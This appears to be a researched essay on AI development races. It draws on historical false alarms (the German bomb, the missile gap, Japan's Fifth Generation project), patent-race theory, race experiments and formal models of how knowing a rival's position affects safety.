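Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after Amodei's essay. The company had raised $81 billion in its listing less than two weeks earlier, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have liked the caution, or thought a six-week delay too short to matter. But Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in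 cryptography. Some people who bought the shares that Monday may have been betting on abilities that Anthropic had not shown anyone.

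## Leads that turned out not to exist

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can yet say how far ahead either company was during 2026, because the evidence is in their own files. Records of some older races are now open, and historians know how little Germany had achieved toward an atomic bomb by 1944, how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, and what became of the "Fifth Generation" computers that Japan announced in 1981–82. In each case, Americans feared a rival that was behind them. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argued from the first two cases that better intelligence could have prevented, or at least delayed, a mistaken US sprint.

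### The German bomb

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in 1938. Germany soon had a stockpile of uranium and a research group under the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who had all left Europe to escape fascism, urged the American government to build a bomb before the Nazis did. The government began the Manhattan Project in earnest in 1942.

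The physicists were right about Germany's head start, but they could not have known what its government would do with it. The United States began its crash programme in 1942, and in June of that year, according to the Bulletin, Hitler decided against one. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Germany's nuclear physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons factories needed the workers and raw materials.

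The Allies took more than two years to find this out. In 1943 the Americans set up the Alsos mission, a unit of scientists and soldiers that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. Two Italian physicists told the mission that a German bomb would probably take at least a decade, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, though neither had worked on one. Firmer evidence came from the university at Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. After the city fell in November 1944, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read their papers, according to HistoryNet. They included correspondence with Heisenberg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as later calling the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence that Germany did not have atomic weapons". Germany's reactor research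 was also far behind.

The first American test was still eight months away. Work continued, and in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The project began out of fear of Germany, but from the winter of 1944 its leaders had other reasons to continue. They were still at war with Japan, and they had already spent enormous sums. The project cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944 alone.

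Fear of Germany also made people less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, recall that the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them kept worrying until the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government pressed ahead partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. By the day of the test, however, the government had known for months how far Germany had got.

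They also quote Einstein's remark in Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". (They have him writing this to President Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier.)

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. It launched Sputnik in October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and they called the difference the missile gap.

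The columnist Joseph Alsop published some of the most alarming numbers, which *The Growing Missile Gap* repeated and attributed to American intelligence. The government's internal forecasts were lower and varied. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) recorded the 1960 forecasts, and papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian show how the forecasts fell sharply in September 1961.

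| Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Alsop, in the press | 1,000 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| All agencies, early September 1961 | "a few" to 125 |
| Joint estimate, late September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Historians' count | 4 |

Even the most sceptical forecasters of 1960 overestimated the Soviet ICBM force by a factor of about twelve. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on duty in January 1960 and had two by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had put its first on duty in September 1959, and by the middle of 1961 it had 42 ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines.

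The 1960 numbers came mostly from deduction. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the joint estimate of August 1960, analysts admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. They reasoned instead from what they knew of Soviet strategy and factories. They also calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple American bomber bases, but found that the answer varied too much with their assumptions to be reliable. They offered three possible programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the lowest, the head of the CIA the middle one and the Air Force the highest.

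In April 1960 a working group led by an Army major, James Clark, correctly reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, according to a history released by the U.S. Department of Defense. The official estimate at the time projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by that summer. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, heard the findings, and the group became permanent, but the August forecast stayed high. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that his colleagues were dismissing signs that the missiles weren't there, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

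Photographs eventually settled the argument. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union only occasionally, so Air Force analysts could always say the missing missiles were in areas nobody had photographed, as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960, and a year later analysts had good coverage of more than half of the territory where missiles were most likely to be. They had also learned that launch sites in the field looked like those at the test range, so they knew what to search for, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there were about 50. The Bulletin repeats a recollection by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, that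 this estimate gave "exactly four". The estimate wasn't that precise, though four seems to have been the true number.

The analysts also worked out why there were so few Soviet ICBMs. The first model was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. They believed that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to build only a handful and wait for a better one. Meanwhile the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. Americans had been right that it could build missiles in quantity, but they had expected those missiles to be ICBMs.

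John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, but the briefing would hardly have changed his mind, since the CIA itself then expected 150 Soviet ICBMs by the following summer. When Kennedy asked how American missiles compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department.

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961, within weeks of taking office, he and his colleagues had concluded that the missile gap was in America's favour. According to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said something similar to reporters in February, and Kennedy was furious to read it in The New York Times. On a White House tape transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, McNamara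 blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy jokes that he was one of the people who spread it.

### The build-up goes on

In the month the estimate of Soviet launchers fell to 10–25, McNamara recommended increasing US ICBMs and submarine missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). He wrote that the Soviet build-up looked "deliberately paced, not a crash program".

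McNamara no longer needed a gap to justify the missiles. He wanted enough to survive a Soviet attack for the United States to strike back at military targets and keep some in reserve to threaten Soviet cities. He also wrote that the United States had "no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered". In case the Soviet programme suddenly grew, he planned to expand factory capacity to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, after which the lead time for new ones would be about 26 months. According to the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962), by December 1962 Kennedy was describing the build-up as a way to deter the Russians, or to strike them if they seemed about to attack.

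Belief in a missile gap sped up American weapons programmes. Bird and Bird, two retired CIA analysts, report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. These programmes acquired their own factories, budgets and military doctrines, and continued after the belief had faded.

The corrected estimate was still useful. Bird and Bird credit it with giving the government its first sound basis in seven years for deciding which weapons to buy, and with exposing Soviet claims of superiority during a crisis over Berlin. It may also have helped McNamara resist the Air Force and Navy, whose plans called for a total of 3,569 missiles and would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. His main argument was that the extra missiles would destroy few extra targets, but he could also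 point out that the two countries would have equal numbers of ICBMs in 1964 even if the Air Force's figures for the Soviet Union proved right.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Unlike the Soviet Union, which hid its missiles, Japan publicized its computer plans. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign delegations to a conference in Tokyo and announced a ten-year project to build machines that could reason. The machines would use many processors at once to run programs written as statements of logic. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), people had expected a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the American moon landing. Japan had already taken large shares of the markets for cars, televisions and memory chips, so its ambitions looked credible.

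According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European officials left the conference believing that Japan organised industrial research better than they did and might come to lead the world in computers. The European Commission set up a research programme called ESPRIT, and in April 1983 Britain announced the Alvey Programme, worth £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay about £200 million. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1983), opposition peers complained that ministers had taken eight months to respond to a committee's proposals. When one peer asked how much Japan was spending, the minister, Lord Trefgarne, said he had "no reliable figures" beyond those in the committee's report but felt sure the amount was "fairly substantial". He also said Britain had no present plans to cooperate with Japan.

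American computer companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in January 1983. Two years later it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Also in 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched Strategic Computing, a programme to develop self-driving reconnaissance vehicles, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help run naval battles. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on it over ten years, according to War on the Rocks.

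*Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) shows how DARPA used fear of a Japanese lead to win funding for its computing programme. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had visited Japan, cowrote a book in 1983 warning that the Japanese were about to take over artificial intelligence, an American invention. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. One senior congressional staff member told DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and the programme's originator, Robert Kahn, had also visited Japan and judged that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, and he said he had gone there partly to collect material for that argument. In a draft from May 1983, Kahn had cited the Soviet Union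 instead of Japan.

DARPA, then, used the Japanese lead as a pretext. Congress seems to have sincerely believed in the lead, and that belief at least sped up funding. The perceived lead more plausibly triggered Alvey and ESPRIT, since European governments had little collaborative research of this kind before the Tokyo conference. But Britain's computer industry had asked for the committee behind Alvey, and it was worried about foreign competition in general.

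Japan's project ended in 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much as the project it was supposed to answer. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals, that Japan's own computer companies did not want the technology, and that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The computer industry had moved in another direction during the decade.

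The American answer, Strategic Computing, did little better. It merged into a high-performance computing programme that dropped the emphasis on AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*. Strategic Computing had also largely ignored computer networks, although Kahn had helped to design the internet's basic protocols. In 1984 Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computers, advised the Pentagon to concentrate on powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving, but by then DARPA had committed itself to thinking machines. Belief in a lead that did not exist may have influenced what DARPA built as well as how fast it built it.

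Some benefits lasted. Japan trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, and Treleaven credits the project with teaching European companies and universities to work together. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by a researcher who evaluated Alvey while it was running, describes Alvey as still the largest British programme of its kind.

### Why the estimates ran high

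Secrecy accounts for much of the first two errors. Bird and Bird list it among the causes of the mistaken belief in a missile gap, along with thin intelligence, biased analysis, Soviet deception and the real success of the Soviet tests. But Japan published its plans, and foreigners still overrated it. They took a government's ambitions as evidence of what it could do, as did the Americans who read China's 2017 AI plan.

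Planning for the worst case added to the error. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people compared them with the number the United States intended to build. That comparison shows a gap even between equals. An AI lab makes the same mistake if it compares the best model a rival might secretly have with its own release schedule.

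Analysts also assumed that the rival wanted what they would have wanted. American planners cared about destroying an enemy's bombers on the ground, so the 1960 analysts asked how many missiles that would take, but never found a figure they could trust. The Air Force insisted that Soviet leaders were seeking outright superiority, while it was asking for 2,300 Minutemen in fixed sites by 1967. Soviet leaders instead chose to wait for a better missile. The physicists of 1942 likewise expected Hitler to want the bomb badly.

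The armed services' forecasts also matched their budget requests. For fiscal year 1963 the Air Force asked for 600 fixed Minutemen and no Polaris missiles, which the Navy's submarines carried. The Navy asked for 160 Polaris missiles and wanted only 100 Minutemen. The Air Force consistently forecast the most Soviet ICBMs, which were the best argument for Minuteman, and the Navy was among those that forecast the fewest. The Arms Control Association cautions that this can't prove motive, since officers may sincerely believe what suits their service. Self-interest doesn't explain much about the refugee physicists either.

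Sometimes the rival encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered, "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that AI advances are easy to fake and that other countries might waste great effort trying to match them. Satellites could disprove Khrushchev's boast because a launch site is large and has a recognisable shape, which is not true of an unreleased model.

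These three cases are famous because the alarm was false, so they can't show how often such alarms are false. Americans have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely.

### Would better intelligence have stopped the race?

The Bulletin's claim is most plausible for the Manhattan Project, because the scientists who began it really were afraid of Germany. If they had known in 1942, before the government had spent much money, what Goudsmit learned in 1944, some might have stayed out and the project might have been smaller or slower. But the Allies would have needed to learn of a German decision that Hitler could have reversed, so they would have had to keep checking for three years. Speer's estimate also implied a German bomb in 1945 or 1946, which was too late only if the war ended by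 then.

During the missile gap, the government was slow to use its better intelligence. Clark's group had the right answer seventeen months before the official estimate was corrected. Even after accepting the correction, the government planned a fifteenfold increase in missiles. More accurate information probably made the American build-up smaller, but didn't stop it. In 1983 Cooper and Kahn still asked for the money even though they had an accurate view of Japan.

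The people who raised these alarms were arguably right to be cautious, given what they knew. The Bulletin says the scientists of 1942 were "surely right" to press for a bomb, and Bird and Bird call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Haotian Ding's formula for when to hurry supports the point. Suppose that hurrying has a downside of 6 and a benefit of only 2 if the rival is not advanced, but a benefit of 100 if it is, because the alternative is a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons. Hurrying is then justified if the probability that the rival is advanced exceeds (6 − 2)/(100 − 2), or about 4%, so someone who thought a German bomb quite unlikely should still have hurried.

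That argument justifies starting, but it has to be reassessed as evidence comes in. By November 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, so under the formula Germany was no longer a reason to hurry. In 1960 the danger was just as grave, but the people writing the estimate already had the Army's dissent and Clark's findings. They could have planned for a surprise, as McNamara did by expanding the Minuteman factories, without telling the country that it was probably behind. The argument is weakest for 1983, when underrating Japan would probably have meant lost sales and the officials asking Congress for money did not believe their own warning.

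## What people do when they think they are behind

In 1942, physicists who thought Germany was ahead urged the American government to hurry. In 2018, Elon Musk told OpenAI's other leaders that they were certain to fail against Google, and left the board the next month. Theorists have found reasons for both reactions. Models of patent races mostly predict that a firm that falls behind will give up, while many people who worry about AI expect a developer that is behind to take risks, for instance by skipping safety tests.

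### Why a laggard might give up

In a patent race, the first firm to finish gets the patent and the others get nothing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race in which two firms must each complete a fixed number of steps. In every round, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only after the round is over.

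A firm that is two steps behind quits at once. Even if it spends the money to take two steps while the leader takes one, it will still be a step behind, and that position is worth nothing. Suppose the patent is worth 20, a fast round costs 2, the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The best the follower can do is tie, which is worth 10 on average, and it ties only if it goes fast while the leader goes slowly. Chasing is therefore profitable only if the leader goes slowly more than 20% of the time. The leader wants to save money but also to avoid a tie, so it goes slowly exactly 20% of the time, which leaves the follower with an expected profit of zero.

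In Harris and Vickers's model (*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that whether a lead makes the other side give up depends on the size of the lead and on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A lead that would make a company quit might not stop a government that thinks losing would be a disaster.

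A trailing firm keeps racing if it has some hope of overtaking the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. It can have that hope if research proceeds in stages, since it may get lucky and reach the next stage first, or if the leader learns of its efforts too late to respond. If that delay is short enough, the trailing firm always drops out, assuming the firms can't both make money by racing to the end.

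AI development doesn't fit these conditions for quitting very well. Breakthroughs arrive unevenly, labs hide their best models, and a lab can do good business while trailing. Google's Gemini app drew hundreds of millions of users while still behind ChatGPT.

### Why a laggard might gamble

If the winner takes everything, a developer that expects to lose has reason to gamble, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. Suppose Birch is six months behind Alder and its usual methods will keep it there. An untried method has a 10% chance of gaining Birch a year and a 90% chance of setting it back a year. On average the method would set Birch back almost ten months, but it raises Birch's chance of winning from zero to 10%. Alder, being ahead, has good reason to avoid such a gamble. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, by Cabral and Anderson, finds this pattern in a general model, where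 patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

A contestant that is behind can do best by gambling when the gap is small and quitting when it is large. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which two contestants pay to stay in and can advance either steadily or by a risky move. The follower takes the risky move, however poor its average return, until it is so far behind that it quits. It holds on longer when the prize is larger relative to the cost of staying in. Without the risky move, it would quit as soon as it fell behind. The leader also takes the risky move to push out a rival that is close to quitting, if that move is on average a little better than the steady one.

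In these models, risk means uncertain progress, and a failed gamble sets back only the firm that made it. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that a laggard may choose a less promising line of research simply because it differs from the leader's. Skipping safety tests is different because it saves time fairly reliably, and a resulting accident may hurt other people. So a laggard's willingness to take risks in research doesn't show that it will take risks with public safety.

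A developer that is behind also has less reason to gamble if coming second is still valuable, because it then has something to lose. The fear that laggards will be reckless is most justified where people believe that only coming first matters, as some do about superintelligence.

### The 2026 race experiment

The most direct test so far is an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Volunteers played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

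Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. When one player was safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

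The paper's formulas give the expected points for a player who makes the same choice in every round, against a rival who does the same:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Player unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe | Player safe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to do what the rival does, whether that is safe or unsafe. Players could do better still by mixing moves. For instance, playing unsafe once and safe from then on beats a rival who is always safe by half a step, at little risk.

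Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, but the results did not support them. They expected safer play at 90% than at 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time. They also expected players who picked riskier gambles in a separate task to race less safely, or at least differently, but found no significant link. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe moves 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. That comparison is a little less certain because 69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group, though nationality did not significantly predict players' choices.

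The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that the predictions had failed. In a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round on, the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of unsafe play. For a player who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with nearly double the odds of playing unsafe next (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001 in the full model; 0.607, p = 0.002 after controlling for the player's own first move).

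The evidence on position is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.238, meaning that players who were ahead played more safely, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Including the first move changed it to −0.296, which was just significant (p = 0.048). For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the relevant coefficients add up to about +0.17, so being ahead went with more unsafe play. In a simpler model without interactions, the coefficient was +0.106, so players who were ahead played slightly less safely, but this was also not significant.

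The researchers' preregistered statistical model ranks the predictors differently. The player's own last move mattered most, and people who had just played unsafe tended to switch to safe. The rival's last move had a coefficient of 0.282, just short of significance (p = 0.057). This model gives each pair its own baseline, so it probably removes some of the resemblance between partners that the other analysis counts as copying.

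Winners played unsafe more often than losers. The rules guarantee this, since an unsafe move covers more ground and the player who makes more of them must win. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. For the same reason, anyone who is ahead partway through has already played unsafe more often than their rival, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of their habits.

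The rules also favoured unsafe play. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could play unsafe without risk and earn more in every round. Nobody could save money by quitting. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who fall behind give up, and it is better evidence that people copy a rival's risks than that falling behind makes them take more risks.

### Laggards who won't quit

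Experiments that let players stop spending suggest that people give up later than theory predicts. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a model from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), in which the leader tries harder than the follower. In the experiment, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the races still had more than one active competitor as the gap widened.

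Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races with 94 people in a Montreal laboratory. They used a version of the 1983 model in which both players learn a little from each other if both invest. Anyone two or more steps behind should have stopped investing, and the table shows what those players did instead.

| Steps behind | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
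|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers who were five or more steps behind did stop about 94% of the time. Leaders also overreacted, choosing high effort 73% of the time with a two-step lead, when they should have coasted. Chasing rarely succeeded, since players who started ahead won about 95% of their races. But a round of high effort cost only 0.8 against a prize of 20, so a follower needed only a slightly better chance of winning to justify it.

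Play moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session. People seem to learn to give up by losing a few races. A company or government racing toward superintelligence won't get that practice, so it may behave more like the beginners.

Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they tended to stop as they neared the finish line. In another experiment, by Aghion and colleagues, fiercer competition raised research spending among players who were level and lowered it among those who were behind. This gives some support to the idea that falling behind discourages players, though they were competing over a series of innovations rather than a single prize.

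### From volunteers to boards and governments

Experiments like these can show that racing doesn't require reckless people. Fernández Domingos and Han's players copied unsafe rivals regardless of their appetite for risk, and the payoffs often gave them good reason to. There is no obvious reason why executives would respond differently to the same incentives. If one lab's shortcut puts a more cautious lab at a disadvantage, even a board of careful people could approve a shortcut of its own.

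Real boards may do this more or less often than the players did. The players could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes, and a setback cost them only their own winnings. An AI accident could hurt millions of outsiders, which might make directors more careful out of conscience or fear of lawsuits, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm. Boards also debate their decisions, take advice and answer to investors.

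The players could see exactly how far each side had come and what the rival had just done, whereas most of the alarms since 2016 concerned positions that outsiders could not see. A player who knows the gap is two steps can decide whether to chase, but Birch's managers have to guess the gap first. A lab that thinks it is one step behind when it is four behind will keep spending long after it should have stopped.

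Companies also have more choices than the players in these experiments. When Microsoft's technology chief concluded in 2019 that the company was years behind, it bought a stake in OpenAI. After ChatGPT, Google lowered its safety standard for some products, which looks like a gamble, but it also held its chatbot back for another six weeks after announcing it. Governments can try to slow the leader down or keep a laggard behind, as the US did with its chip controls. Silipo's players could cooperate with a rival, but the players in Montreal and Fernández Domingos and Han's players could neither join a rival nor hinder one.

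Some researchers have replaced the human players with AI agents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put seven models through the same race game and first checked whether they understood it. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected winnings. Some later choices changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic under the same rules. The models also differed widely in how they responded to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. The choices of an agent that has lost track of the score reveal little about how it responds to losing, so for now these simulations are a poor substitute for people.

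Governments are the hardest case to study through experiments. In Liu's model, the larger the prize, the further behind a follower can be and still gamble. Officials who think a rival's victory would mean permanent domination see the prize as almost unlimited, and an experiment with £2 at stake can't reproduce that.

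## What formal models say about knowing a rival's position

In mathematical models of races, rivals who know each other's positions only sometimes calm down, although the missile gap might suggest that the trouble with races is guesswork.

"Transparency" can mean that rivals learn each other's *position* (how capable each of them is), learn about each other's *safety* (such as how careful a rival is or how it makes a system less dangerous), or learn whether a rival has *stopped* or slowed down. These have different effects in the models.

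### Why ignorance can be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper with a discouraging result, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

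A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alder leads Birch by 0.3, both know it, and their enmity is 1. If Alder chose a safety level of 0.5, Birch could win by choosing a little under 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. If Alder chose 0.3, Birch would have to abandon all precautions to draw level, and would gain nothing by winning. So Alder chooses 0.3, which carries a 70% risk of disaster. If Birch were only 0.1 behind, the risk would be 90%.

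A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. If it is strong, it can assume that its rivals are probably weaker and take more care. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Solving the formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
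|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". In the model, teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability. That was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

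### Adding luck

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. They write capability as *x*, safety as *s* and performance as *k* = *x* − *s*, and give the first of two rivals this chance of winning:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, both developers are equally likely to win. If *m* is 4, a developer with a lead of 0.5 wins 88% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's. The payoffs are the same as before, with enmity now written as η.

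An example shows what happens to Alder and Birch when *m* = 4 and η = 1. The example is not in the paper, but it uses the same equations. With η = 1, a lab's expected payoff is its safety level times its chance of winning. Cutting safety a little raises the second number and lowers the first, and the two effects balance when

*s* = 1 / (*m* × the rival's chance of winning),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If the labs are level, each has a 50% chance, so each chooses 1/(4 × 0.5), or 0.5. Whoever wins, the risk of disaster is 50%.

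If Alder is one unit ahead, the formula gives it a value above 1, so it takes full precautions, while Birch chooses about 0.32. These precautions use up most of Alder's lead, leaving it a performance advantage of 0.32 and a 78% chance of winning. A disaster now requires Birch to win (22%) and then fail (68%), so the risk is about 15%.

The labs may also be wrong about where they stand. The next table assumes that a mistaken lab acts as if its belief were true and its rival shared it.

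| True positions | What each lab believes | Safety levels | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | The truth | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Alder one unit ahead | The truth | 1 and 0.32 | 15% |
| Alder one unit ahead | They are level | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Level | It is one unit behind | 0.32 and 0.32 | 68% |
| Alder one unit ahead | It is one unit behind | 0.32 and 0.32 | 68% |
| Level or one unit apart, with equal odds | Only those odds | 0.93 and 0.93 | 7% |

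The risk is highest, at 68%, when both labs think they are behind, whether or not one of them is really ahead. If both learned their true positions, the risk would fall to 15% if Alder is ahead, but only to 50% if they are level.

The last row is another case of Armstrong's curse. A lab benefits from cutting corners mainly when the labs are level, and here neither can tell whether they are, so both stay careful. If they could see their positions, they would face a 50% risk half the time and a 15% risk the other half, or about 32% on average. Real labs would not be this uncertain, though, because they know too much about themselves.

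When Birch learns that it is behind, it cuts its safety level from 0.5 to 0.32, as the fear of reckless laggards would suggest. The risk still falls, because Alder can be careful and usually win. If the labs were two units apart, Birch would be even more reckless, but it would win so rarely that the risk would be about 0.5%. Birch's recklessness also depends on enmity (η). With η = 0.5 and a gap of one unit, Birch would choose a safety level of 0.76, and two tied labs would both choose full safety.

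### When openness helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare secrecy, in which each country knows only its own capability, with openness, in which both know both. For η = 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, openness is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. (If neither country knows even its own capability, the race is always at least as safe as it is under secrecy.)

The switch happens because openness and secrecy are dangerous in different situations. Under openness, the danger comes from rivals who can see that they are close. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains them little, so they quickly become careful. Two level labs with η = 1 take no risk if *m* is 2 or less, a 50% risk if it is 4 and an 80% risk if it is 10. Under secrecy, the danger comes from weak countries that know they are weak and gamble. They sometimes win by luck when decisiveness is low, but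 when decisiveness is high they seldom win unless their rival is weak too.

The paper matches these situations with four historical cases. In the space race, Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival had launched a satellite first, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had let drift. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret. It assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990, but no rival raced to match it because nobody knew how far it had got. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries can see that they are too far behind the nuclear powers to catch up, and they don't try. The fourth case is the missile gap, where secrecy led the United States to think it was behind.

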